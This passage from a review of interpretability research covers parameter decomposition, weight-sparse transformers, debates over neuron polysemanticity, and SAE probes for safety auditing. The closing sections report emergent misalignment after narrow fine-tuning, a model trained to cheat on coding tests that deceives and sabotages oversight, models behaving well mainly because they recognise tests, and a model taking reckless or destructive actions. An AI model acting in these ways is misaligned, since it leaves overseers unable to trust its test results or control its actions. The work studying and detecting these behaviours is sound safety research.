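The language model decomposed with VPD is tiny by current standards, but decomposing it took a much larger transformer, which reads activations from every layer and predicts all the importances. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give imply that this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. Jenner's objection to SAEs, that they make the description longer, therefore applies to VPD in a different form. A defender could reply that the importance network isn't part of the explanation, because it only predicts the results of ablations, which researchers can check directly. But researchers still need the network to know which 205 subcomponents matter on a new text. Bushnaq and colleagues hope that better adversaries and importance networks will help the method scale. They also suggest decomposing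 a model for only one kind of text, which might take much less compute.

VPD has five loss terms to balance, and its developers are not confident that they chose the best ones. In the 2025 toy experiments, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the method assigned several subcomponents to one feature when the importance penalty was too small, and split a mechanism that should have stayed whole when the penalty was too large. Results on the multi-layer toy networks also depended on the random seed. In a toy network, researchers can tell when a setting is wrong because they know the correct answer, but with a language model they have to rely on indirect signs such as reconstruction error and adversarial robustness.

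Some subcomponents still look polysemantic. For example, one of the four that carry "female" in the princess example also responds to scientific text. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, so they use rank and frequency of use as proxies. Their method minimises the length of the description of the weights a model uses on an input, but this does not guarantee a short description of what those weights compute together. It leaves the interactions between subcomponents inside the MLP's nonlinear neurons mostly unexplained.

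All three methods assume that a network has separate mechanisms and uses only some of them on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted, because otherwise nobody could divide a network into working parts. There is some reason to believe it, since a ReLU neuron that is off, for instance, contributes nothing, whatever its weights are. The low number of important subcomponents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training rewards low numbers, just as SAE training rewards sparse latents. If a model instead spread part of its computation thinly over nearly all of its weights, VPD would still return a list of important subcomponents. The adversary's success against the subcomponents marked unimportant is compatible with this, although it could also reflect harmless interference or incomplete training.

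## Using a model's own neurons as the unit

SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition all need extra training to find a network's parts, and that training affects which parts researchers find. Neurons don't need this training because they are already in the model. Sharkey rejected them in 2024 because a polysemantic neuron needs a long description, but researchers have since returned to them. Some train models whose neurons have fewer connections or are active less often, and Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most neurons in ordinary models are already readable.

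### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while keeping nearly all of their weights at zero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training should tend to give each concept its own neuron.

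After every training step, the algorithm keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two weights from a matrix containing 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, the matrix becomes 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. The share of weights it keeps starts at 100 per cent and falls gradually. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero at the end. The activations are mildly sparse too, with about one in four non-zero.

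Even these models have too many connections to read all at once, so Gao and colleagues pruned the models for one task at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they trained an on/off switch for every node. A node can be a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. A node that is off stays at its average value over the training text. They searched for the fewest nodes that reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. These nodes and the non-zero weights (edges) between them form the circuit.

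### How a sparse model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron to decide where to look. The last token therefore attends to the opening mark.
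3. The head copies the second neuron's value from there, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

As a made-up example, suppose the first neuron gives the opening mark an attention score of 5 and the other 20 tokens score 0. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or about 88 per cent, of the head's attention. If the second neuron is +1 on a double mark and −1 on a single one, the head writes about +0.88 or −0.88 respectively, and the sign determines the answer.

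The two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so a person can check them all. But when Gao and colleagues looked at the whole training distribution, they found that some of the nodes also responded to other things.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes a nested list with two brackets. Two in 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment should make it wrongly close a flat list with two.

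Gao and colleagues found both errors in the model. The long-list error occurred even without pruning and in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting these mistakes is much better evidence than a low task loss, because the researchers had not used those inputs to find the circuit. But the circuit is not fully isolated. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the nodes the researchers left out of their simplified account have another 1,217.

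### Smaller circuits, much more compute

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Removing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights improves on both. However, Gao and colleagues could not yet go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Current hardware handles scattered non-zero weights poorly, and many neurons stop activating during training. They do not expect to train frontier models this way. They suggest building a series of sparse models up to the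 level of GPT-3, in the hope that larger dense models use similar circuits.

Gao and colleagues also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one. Before each attention block and MLP, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. They call each encoder-decoder pair a bridge. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other with little change in the predictions.

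In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They set the sparse model's "quote type" channel to the value it takes for a single quote, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. A similar edit to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

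These results are preliminary and come from four-layer models. They show that a direction found through the sparse model affects the dense one, but not that the two models use the same circuit. Each bridge also works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it has some of the same problems as other learned dictionaries.

### Circuits that work for the wrong reasons

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones. The circuits looked interpretable, but several did not match what the unpruned model was doing.

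One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to put "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word roughly 95 per cent probability. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. It is some reassurance that the nonsense task took more nodes, but pruning still found a circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn.

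In the real pronoun task, the original model used an attention head that attended to the name. The pruned circuit had lost the parts that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes were active almost only on names. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that responded positively to male names in the original model and negatively to female names in the pruned one.

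The clearest failure was on a task with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The researcher pruned using only pairs of opposite gender. A circuit can get these right by using the first person's gender, or by a shortcut, choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. If Mia is replaced with Samuel, the shortcut wrongly gives "her". The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender pairs, so it wasn't relying on the shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that used only the shortcut.

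Normalisation may explain part of this. Just before it scores the next token, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose 20 nodes each add 1 towards the right answer, in a vector of length 40. If pruning keeps only one of them and the vector shrinks to length 2, the right answer still makes up half the length, so after rescaling that one node adds as much to the right answer's score as all 20 did before. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its original values, circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation isn't the whole problem.

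The researcher acknowledged that this criticism applies to pruning, not to sparse training. The replication mostly set inactive nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but circuits found that way needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues had already warned that their ablations were an imperfect test of faithfulness. Their bracket circuit at least passed a test on new inputs, which the two-person circuits often failed.

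A commenter on the replication who works on parameter decomposition described the same problem in that field. The commenter recommended random or adversarial ablations, like those that exposed the misleading "princess" circuit, and suspected that recent research on ordinary neurons had the same weakness.

### What a single weight does

Another way to avoid misleading circuits is to study a model's weights without choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked when each weight matters across a model's whole training distribution. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python rules describing those tokens. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse code model, a rule was that the token is "import" or "from".

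To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere, then restored it first only where the rule applied and then only where it did not. Suppose removal raises the prediction loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, which recovers 90 per cent of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, which recovers 10 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.9. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

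The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. The story models come from the replication. The last column counts only weights whose rules held up reliably over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
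| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for the sparse models, while the ICML abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent, which matches the "new text" column. The sparse models do much better on every measure. About a quarter of the sparse models' weights with a large effect on predictions passed the strictest test.

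Even so, at least 85 per cent of the non-zero weights failed that test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation, but this counts the zeros, which make up 98 or 99 per cent of all the weights. Their rules could miss some weights that have a simple purpose, because the rules mostly cover one token or its neighbours and can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person".

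A rule also describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. It can still reveal detail that a neuron's label leaves out. For example, one neuron in the code model seemed simply to detect digits, but its nine input weights had separate rules, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Sparse activity instead of sparse wiring

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights dense and limited how many neurons could be active. They trained 35 models on short children's stories and chose one with five layers as their main model. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons and applies the TopK rule from SAEs, so only the eight most active neurons pass on a value for each token.

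In a detection test, automatic labels for 100 of the sparse model's neurons were 87 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy was 61 per cent for a dense model with the same prediction loss and 67 per cent for a dense model with equally wide MLPs. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the first dense model to reach the same loss. Within the range tested, making activity eight times sparser required MLPs only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. Korznikov and colleagues hope that larger models could also use wider MLPs in exchange for sparser activity.

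Their circuits are also small. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. Keeping only eleven neurons preserves at least 95 per cent of that probability, and removing them cuts it to about a fifth. For 14 of 15 other prompts, the researchers found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that met the same standard. But they chose each circuit for one prompt and set all other neurons to zero, so the circuits could be false explanations of the same kind as in the replication.

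The model is more useful for testing other methods, because researchers know which neurons produce each MLP's output. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving both the correct number of latents. They compared each neuron's output direction with the closest direction each method had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder but 0.47 for the SAE, even though every output was the kind of sparse sum an SAE is designed to recover.

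They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each sparse neuron's activity was concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, but each dense neuron drew on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons that activate on "own", "they", "together" and "upon", each with its own effect on the next word. Compression can therefore produce polysemantic neurons in a model that processes real text. However, the dense layer learned only to copy the sparse layer, so the experiment does not show how polysemantic a normally trained network will be.

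### The cat, the fox and the car

Cammarata made his case in "Neural Networks are Already Clean", an essay published on 15 October 2026. He had worked on the early circuits research in InceptionV1 and on OpenAI's 2023 project to label neurons with GPT-4. In the essay, he reinterprets a standard example of polysemanticity, the InceptionV1 neuron that fires for cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

Cammarata thinks this neuron detects a pointed V shape. The Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that V-shaped flames activate it and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. These examples make the explanation more convincing. Unlike "cats and cars", "V shape" predicts that only some cats and cars will activate the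 neuron. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred similar neurons, each of which responds to a pose shared by different objects.

He calls the more general pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and later detects related things too. For example, a language model's neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its meanings were arbitrary. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on Bengali text and strings of Base64. When Cammarata decoded the Base64, he found "pr" words there too.

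### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron that seems to have several meanings therefore does not establish superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an earlier post, gives three other ways that polysemantic neurons can arise.

The features may be perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons. For example, if two neurons can take positive or negative values, "French" might point along (0.8, 0.6) and "legal text" along (−0.6, 0.8). Both features activate the second neuron, but their dot product is zero, so the model can read each one without interference from the other. Researchers could separate them just by rotating the axes.

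A model may also represent features non-linearly. One neuron could signal French with a strength of 1 and German with a strength of 2. It would look like a neuron for both languages, although its exact value separates them. The bracket circuit similarly uses the strength of one channel to represent nesting depth.

A representation may also be compositional without having separate features. For example, three on/off neurons could encode eight animals as the patterns 000 to 111. Each neuron would fire for four animals that may have nothing else in common, and only the whole pattern would identify an animal.

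Cammarata's explanation attributes more of the problem to the observer. A commenter under the same post had made a similar point using the example of a neuron that tracks entropy. Someone who didn't know about entropy might notice that the neuron responds both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and conclude that it was polysemantic.

These explanations don't rule out superposition. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons where superposition was impossible. Korznikov and colleagues produced polysemantic neurons by compression. Cammarata asks how common each cause is in ordinary networks.

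### What "one main job" means

Using newer AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, compared with the 1.7 per cent that the 2023 project could explain. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

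With 500 neurons, chance would move the 70 per cent figure by only about four points either way. The larger problem is that the 2023 figure measures something different. In 2023, a label had to account for more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations, whereas in the new audit a neuron can count as having one main job even if it has small offshoots. Cammarata recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and looking for a description that doesn't rely on lists of nouns.

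A neuron can easily pass the new test and fail the old one. Suppose it fires at strength 10 on its main concept, which appears in one token in 1,000, and at strength 5 on related concepts, which appear in five in 1,000. Someone could fairly say that it has one main job, but a label naming only the main concept would explain about 44 per cent of the variance in its activation, below the 2023 threshold. Better tools have surely improved the labels too, but the two percentages don't show by how much.

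The Qwen figure also uses a different unit, the pole. A neuron in Qwen3-32B can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata presumably calls each of these sides a pole. If a neuron is positive on legal text and negative on recipes, each pole could have one job while the neuron has two. This rarely matters in GPT-2 XL, whose neurons can hardly go below zero. The rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent therefore involves a change of test, and the rise from 70 to 90 per cent involves a change of model and unit.

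The Qwen categories have no obvious place for a pole with two unrelated meanings. If nobody can connect the meanings, the pole may be counted as "not yet understood", even if the model combines them arbitrarily. A fair test would mix examples from two unrelated neurons and check how often the same procedure finds one meaning for the mixture. Korznikov and colleagues' compressed layer would be another good test, because researchers know what each of its neurons combines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper.

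### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but told readers not to change their view of the field much. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and several of its examples still look polysemantic. The definition seems reasonable if "V shape" counts as one meaning. But it is harder to see which neurons would fail it if a neuron can keep adding loosely related offshoots.

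He also doubts that understanding most of what a neuron does gives a complete picture. Something could remain hidden in weak activations, which Cammarata accepts that neurons make some use of, or in combinations of neurons. In Nanda's example, reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and labels for single neurons would not show which pairs matter.

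Cammarata answers that each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. Like Sharkey, he therefore wants to map the whole network before looking for something like deception. He expects larger models to help, because their neurons seem to be more specialised. That is plausible, but nobody has yet used such a map to explain a large model's behaviour.

Other reactions varied. An OpenAI employee called the essay a historic moment, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, was sceptical. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball was hopeful but warned that Cammarata could be wrong about the finding or about what it means.

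### What would remain for SAEs

If most neurons have a single function, SAEs lose their main advantage over MLP neurons. Neurons leave no reconstruction error, don't change from one dictionary training run to the next, and are already linked by the model's own connections. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and traces circuits through them. This meets Sharkey's demand for a short mathematical description, but not his demand for short descriptions in words.

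SAEs can still find features that are hard to see in individual neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton used them to split some of that model's polysemantic neurons into features that looked more monosemantic. But an SAE might also split a neuron that really does detect V shapes into "cat face" and "car front" latents. Those latents would be easier to label even if the model never made the distinction. Researchers could check whether later layers treat the two cases differently.

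Cammarata's claim also covers only a transformer's MLPs, not its attention blocks or residual stream. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, told The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he expects researchers to need several tools. He considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already, but would use parameter decomposition for attention and look for multi-dimensional features in the residual stream.

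## Detecting and auditing unsafe behaviour

Sharkey's fifth objective was to use knowledge of a model's internals for safety. Most safety tests give a model inputs and judge its outputs, so they miss any problem that the chosen inputs don't trigger. He proposed four ways internal evidence could improve on these tests.

Red-teamers, who search for inputs that make a model fail, could search for inputs that activate a worrying combination of features, even if the output looks innocent. They could also start from a worrying feature in a late layer, find the earlier features that activate it, and work back to an input. Benchmarks could specify the activations that a standard set of inputs should cause, instead of the answers the model should give. Evaluators could predict capabilities that nobody has yet elicited by checking whether a model has the representations those capabilities require.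 Developers could compare alignment methods by how each changes a model's internals, and the comparison might also reveal gaps in the training data.

Sharkey expected these applications to use deep descriptions of decompiled networks. No large model has yet been decompiled or described in that depth, so researchers have tested his ideas with partial tools, mostly an SAE on a single layer. Much of the evidence comes from comparing the SAE with simpler methods.

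### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAE latents help to detect harmful requests. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which gives each activation *x* the score

*w* · *x* + *b*.

Training sets the direction *w* and the constant *b*. An ordinary, or dense, probe can use any direction. The researchers compared dense probes with sparse ones that could use only a few SAE latents.

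There was good reason to expect sparse probes to cope better than dense ones with unfamiliar prompts. Suppose every harmful prompt in the training data happens to end with a bracket, and no harmless prompt does. A dense probe might score prompts as 0.5 × harmful intent + 0.5 × bracket. On new data, a harmful prompt without a bracket and a harmless prompt with one would both score 0.5. A sparse probe that used only a "harmful request" latent would still tell them apart.

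The team used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 for the final test. They disguised harmful training prompts with four jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. The final test used different sources of prompts and two new jailbreaks. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. The correct label depended on what the user wanted, whether or not the model complied.

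Dense probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Probes with a single latent could not even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The SAEs' training data had not included the chat model's own conversations, so the team trained them further on chats, which closed only about half the gap.

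The researchers also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This probe could use any direction rather than a limited number of latents, but it also did significantly worse on the new prompts. The SAE had therefore discarded information about harmful intent, so the limit on latents wasn't the only cause of the failure.

The SAEs did help with the data by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, including whether they ended in brackets. The team removed those differences before the comparison. This probably helped the dense probes, which might otherwise have relied on formatting. The team thought it could have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

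After this result and several disappointing ones from other groups, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues said SAEs were still useful but unlikely to transform interpretability. They recommended dense probes as a way to monitor frontier models with little compute.

### Probes on 113 datasets

A test on a single concept might be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence implies another. It mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

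For each task, the researchers chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a classifier on them. They compared this with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

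They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the five standard methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and used it on the test data. An extra method can make the result worse. For example, if an SAE probe scores 0.92 in validation and logistic regression scores 0.90, the SAE probe is picked, but logistic regression may do better on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

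SAEs seemed more likely to help when the training data were poor, so Kantamneni and colleagues made the data worse in four ways:

- They reduced the number of training examples, to as few as two.
- They changed the balance between the classes, so that positive examples made up anything from 5 to 95 per cent.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- On eight tasks, they tested the classifiers on a different kind of text from the training data, such as a translation.

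SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the kind of text changed. One latent shows why. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French. An auditor who trusted the label "mentions of living rooms" would not have expected this failure.

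An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. It collected each latent's highest value across the whole text, while most probes read only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this too, then gave the standard methods a better way to use the whole text:

| Comparison | Tasks won by SAE probes |
|---|---|
| Both read only the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probes read every token, standard methods read the last | 19.6% |
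| Both can read every token | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent gain disappeared once the comparison was fair. The researchers also tried eight SAE designs released over about two years. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The most favourable result for SAEs came from a well-known grammar dataset that contains wrong labels. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled as correct. A majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels in a sample of the dataset. Logistic regression also exposed the bad labels, but a classifier based on the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. This makes sense because a dense probe can learn the mistakes in its labels, while a single latent has little capacity to fit them.

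### A fair test of SAEs?

Marks, one of the researchers behind sparse feature circuits, argued that these experiments tested the wrong thing. They tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, which he said might be false even with a perfect SAE. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents' labels and decide which ones the classifier may use.

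Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of this, using a language model to rank the labels by relevance. On two of three tasks with changed text, dropping the less relevant latents improved AUC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by changing the text.

Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of "harmful intent" may differ slightly from the dataset's. If an SAE finds the model's version, a probe that learns the dataset's version will score better on the dataset, even though the SAE describes the model more faithfully. The commenter suggested testing how well latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

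Both objections weaken the case against SAEs as descriptions of a model, but they matter less for monitoring, where the aim is to catch harmful requests. The DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is important in itself, and that it would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse, but not by so much. Marks's objection also doesn't explain why a dense probe did worse on the SAE's reconstructions.

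### Looking for a hidden objective

Training a probe requires examples of what it should detect. An auditor may not have any, or may not even know what the problem is. A blind auditing game in March 2025 was closer to this situation, which is the one Sharkey had in mind, because teams had to find an objective hidden in a model without knowing what it was.

According to Marks, who worked on the game, SAE-based techniques initially seemed the best available for tasks like this, but semantic search, which finds texts by meaning instead of exact wording, also worked well. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had thought, and that interpretability has an advantage on fewer tasks than he had hoped.

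The company that trained a model can search its training data, but an outside auditor usually can't. Some objectives might also arise from rewards during training without ever appearing in a document. Evidence from the model's internals could still be valuable in both cases, but the auditing game does not test either one.

### The toxic persona

When developers fine-tune a model on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, it may start to behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After other researchers discovered this behaviour, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used SAEs to investigate it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, among other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, the resulting model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi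 scheme and counterfeiting.

To find out what had changed, they compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to reveal the misbehaviour, and measured the change in each of an SAE's 2.1 million latents.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most.
3. They steered the original model by adding each latent's direction to its activations, and narrowed the list to the ten latents that produced the most misaligned answers.
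4. They read texts that strongly activated those ten.

The latent with the strongest effect fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Such a character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the character, along with the rest of its behaviour.

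The change in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. It also gave an early warning when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The latent became substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the models still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which also scored 0 per cent on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests.

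This is the best published evidence that a latent can reveal a problem that a standard behavioural test misses. However, the researchers had chosen the latent because of its role in models that were already badly misaligned. To test whether they could have found it without knowing about the misbehaviour, they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were among the 100 that rose most. An auditor who read all 100 descriptions would have seen them, but would still have had to recognise them as important. The steering test could not have helped, because it requires a known behaviour to measure.

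*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) shows how much sorting this might involve. The researchers classified the 200 latents whose activation rose most and the 200 whose activation fell most in several other misaligned models. Most had no obvious connection to alignment and tracked things like individual tokens or conversation structure. Still, the same few relevant categories appeared in every model. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

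Developers may be able to prepare such a monitor before a model becomes misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning, and extracts them from a model that has not been made misaligned. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation. It also means that developers could monitor these directions from the start of fine-tuning, though only for this kind of misalignment.

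Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a language model could reliably grade it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the harmful change was likely to stand out. They say SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler methods did.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Behavioural tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a safety report published with the model in 2025, describes 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. The model took no misaligned actions, but in more than 80 per cent of its responses it remarked that the scenario might be a test.

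Anthropic trained an SAE on a middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On several sets of test scenarios, the ten latents whose activity had risen most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. On the artificial scenarios, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the latents could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

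The researchers then inhibited these and other latents by pushing the model's activations in the opposite direction. They also inhibited four directions that they had found without an SAE, each by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another. One pair of sentences was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

All 14 directions reduced the model's remarks about being tested. Most left its rate of misaligned actions at zero or raised it to between 1 and 5 per cent, and the largest increase was to 8 or 9 per cent. Inhibiting ten random latents at the same strength caused no misaligned actions, so the increases were not just caused by disrupting the model. The effect also depended on the test. In 50 sabotage scenarios, misaligned actions rose from none to at most a few, and in scenarios about financial crime they stayed at zero. Even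 with the largest increase, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often than Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11 per cent of the artificial scenarios.

This is good evidence that the model behaves well partly, but not entirely, because it recognises tests. The latents were much less useful for predicting individual responses. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, their natural activity distinguished misaligned actions from acceptable ones only slightly better than chance. Anthropic also found no latents related to deception or secrecy among those that had changed most. It rightly warned that this did not rule out deception, since an SAE can miss many features.

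Later system cards use similar methods more routinely. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic describes SAE features and attribution graphs as practical tools for investigating behaviour. According to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, inhibiting the model's recognition of tests modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. One explanation in the passage is that the model might cooperate more with misuse in real conversations than in tests. Another is that the model might recognise misuse partly by suspecting that something is staged, in which case that suspicion would also protect real users.

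Anthropic monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview with an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card, reports that the SAE's latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The companion notes in *Section 4b* explain that an automated system regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged some of them using latents for deception, cheating, distress and awareness of tests. This comes closest to Sharkey's idea of a benchmark on internal activations. It is not quite his version of red-teaming, because the system filters existing transcripts and does not search for new inputs.

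The card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model represents these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. Developers could not learn this from a record of the actions alone, and it affects how they should fix the problem, because teaching a model that an action is forbidden will not help much if the model already represents it as forbidden. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

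### Known targets, unknown targets and missing labels

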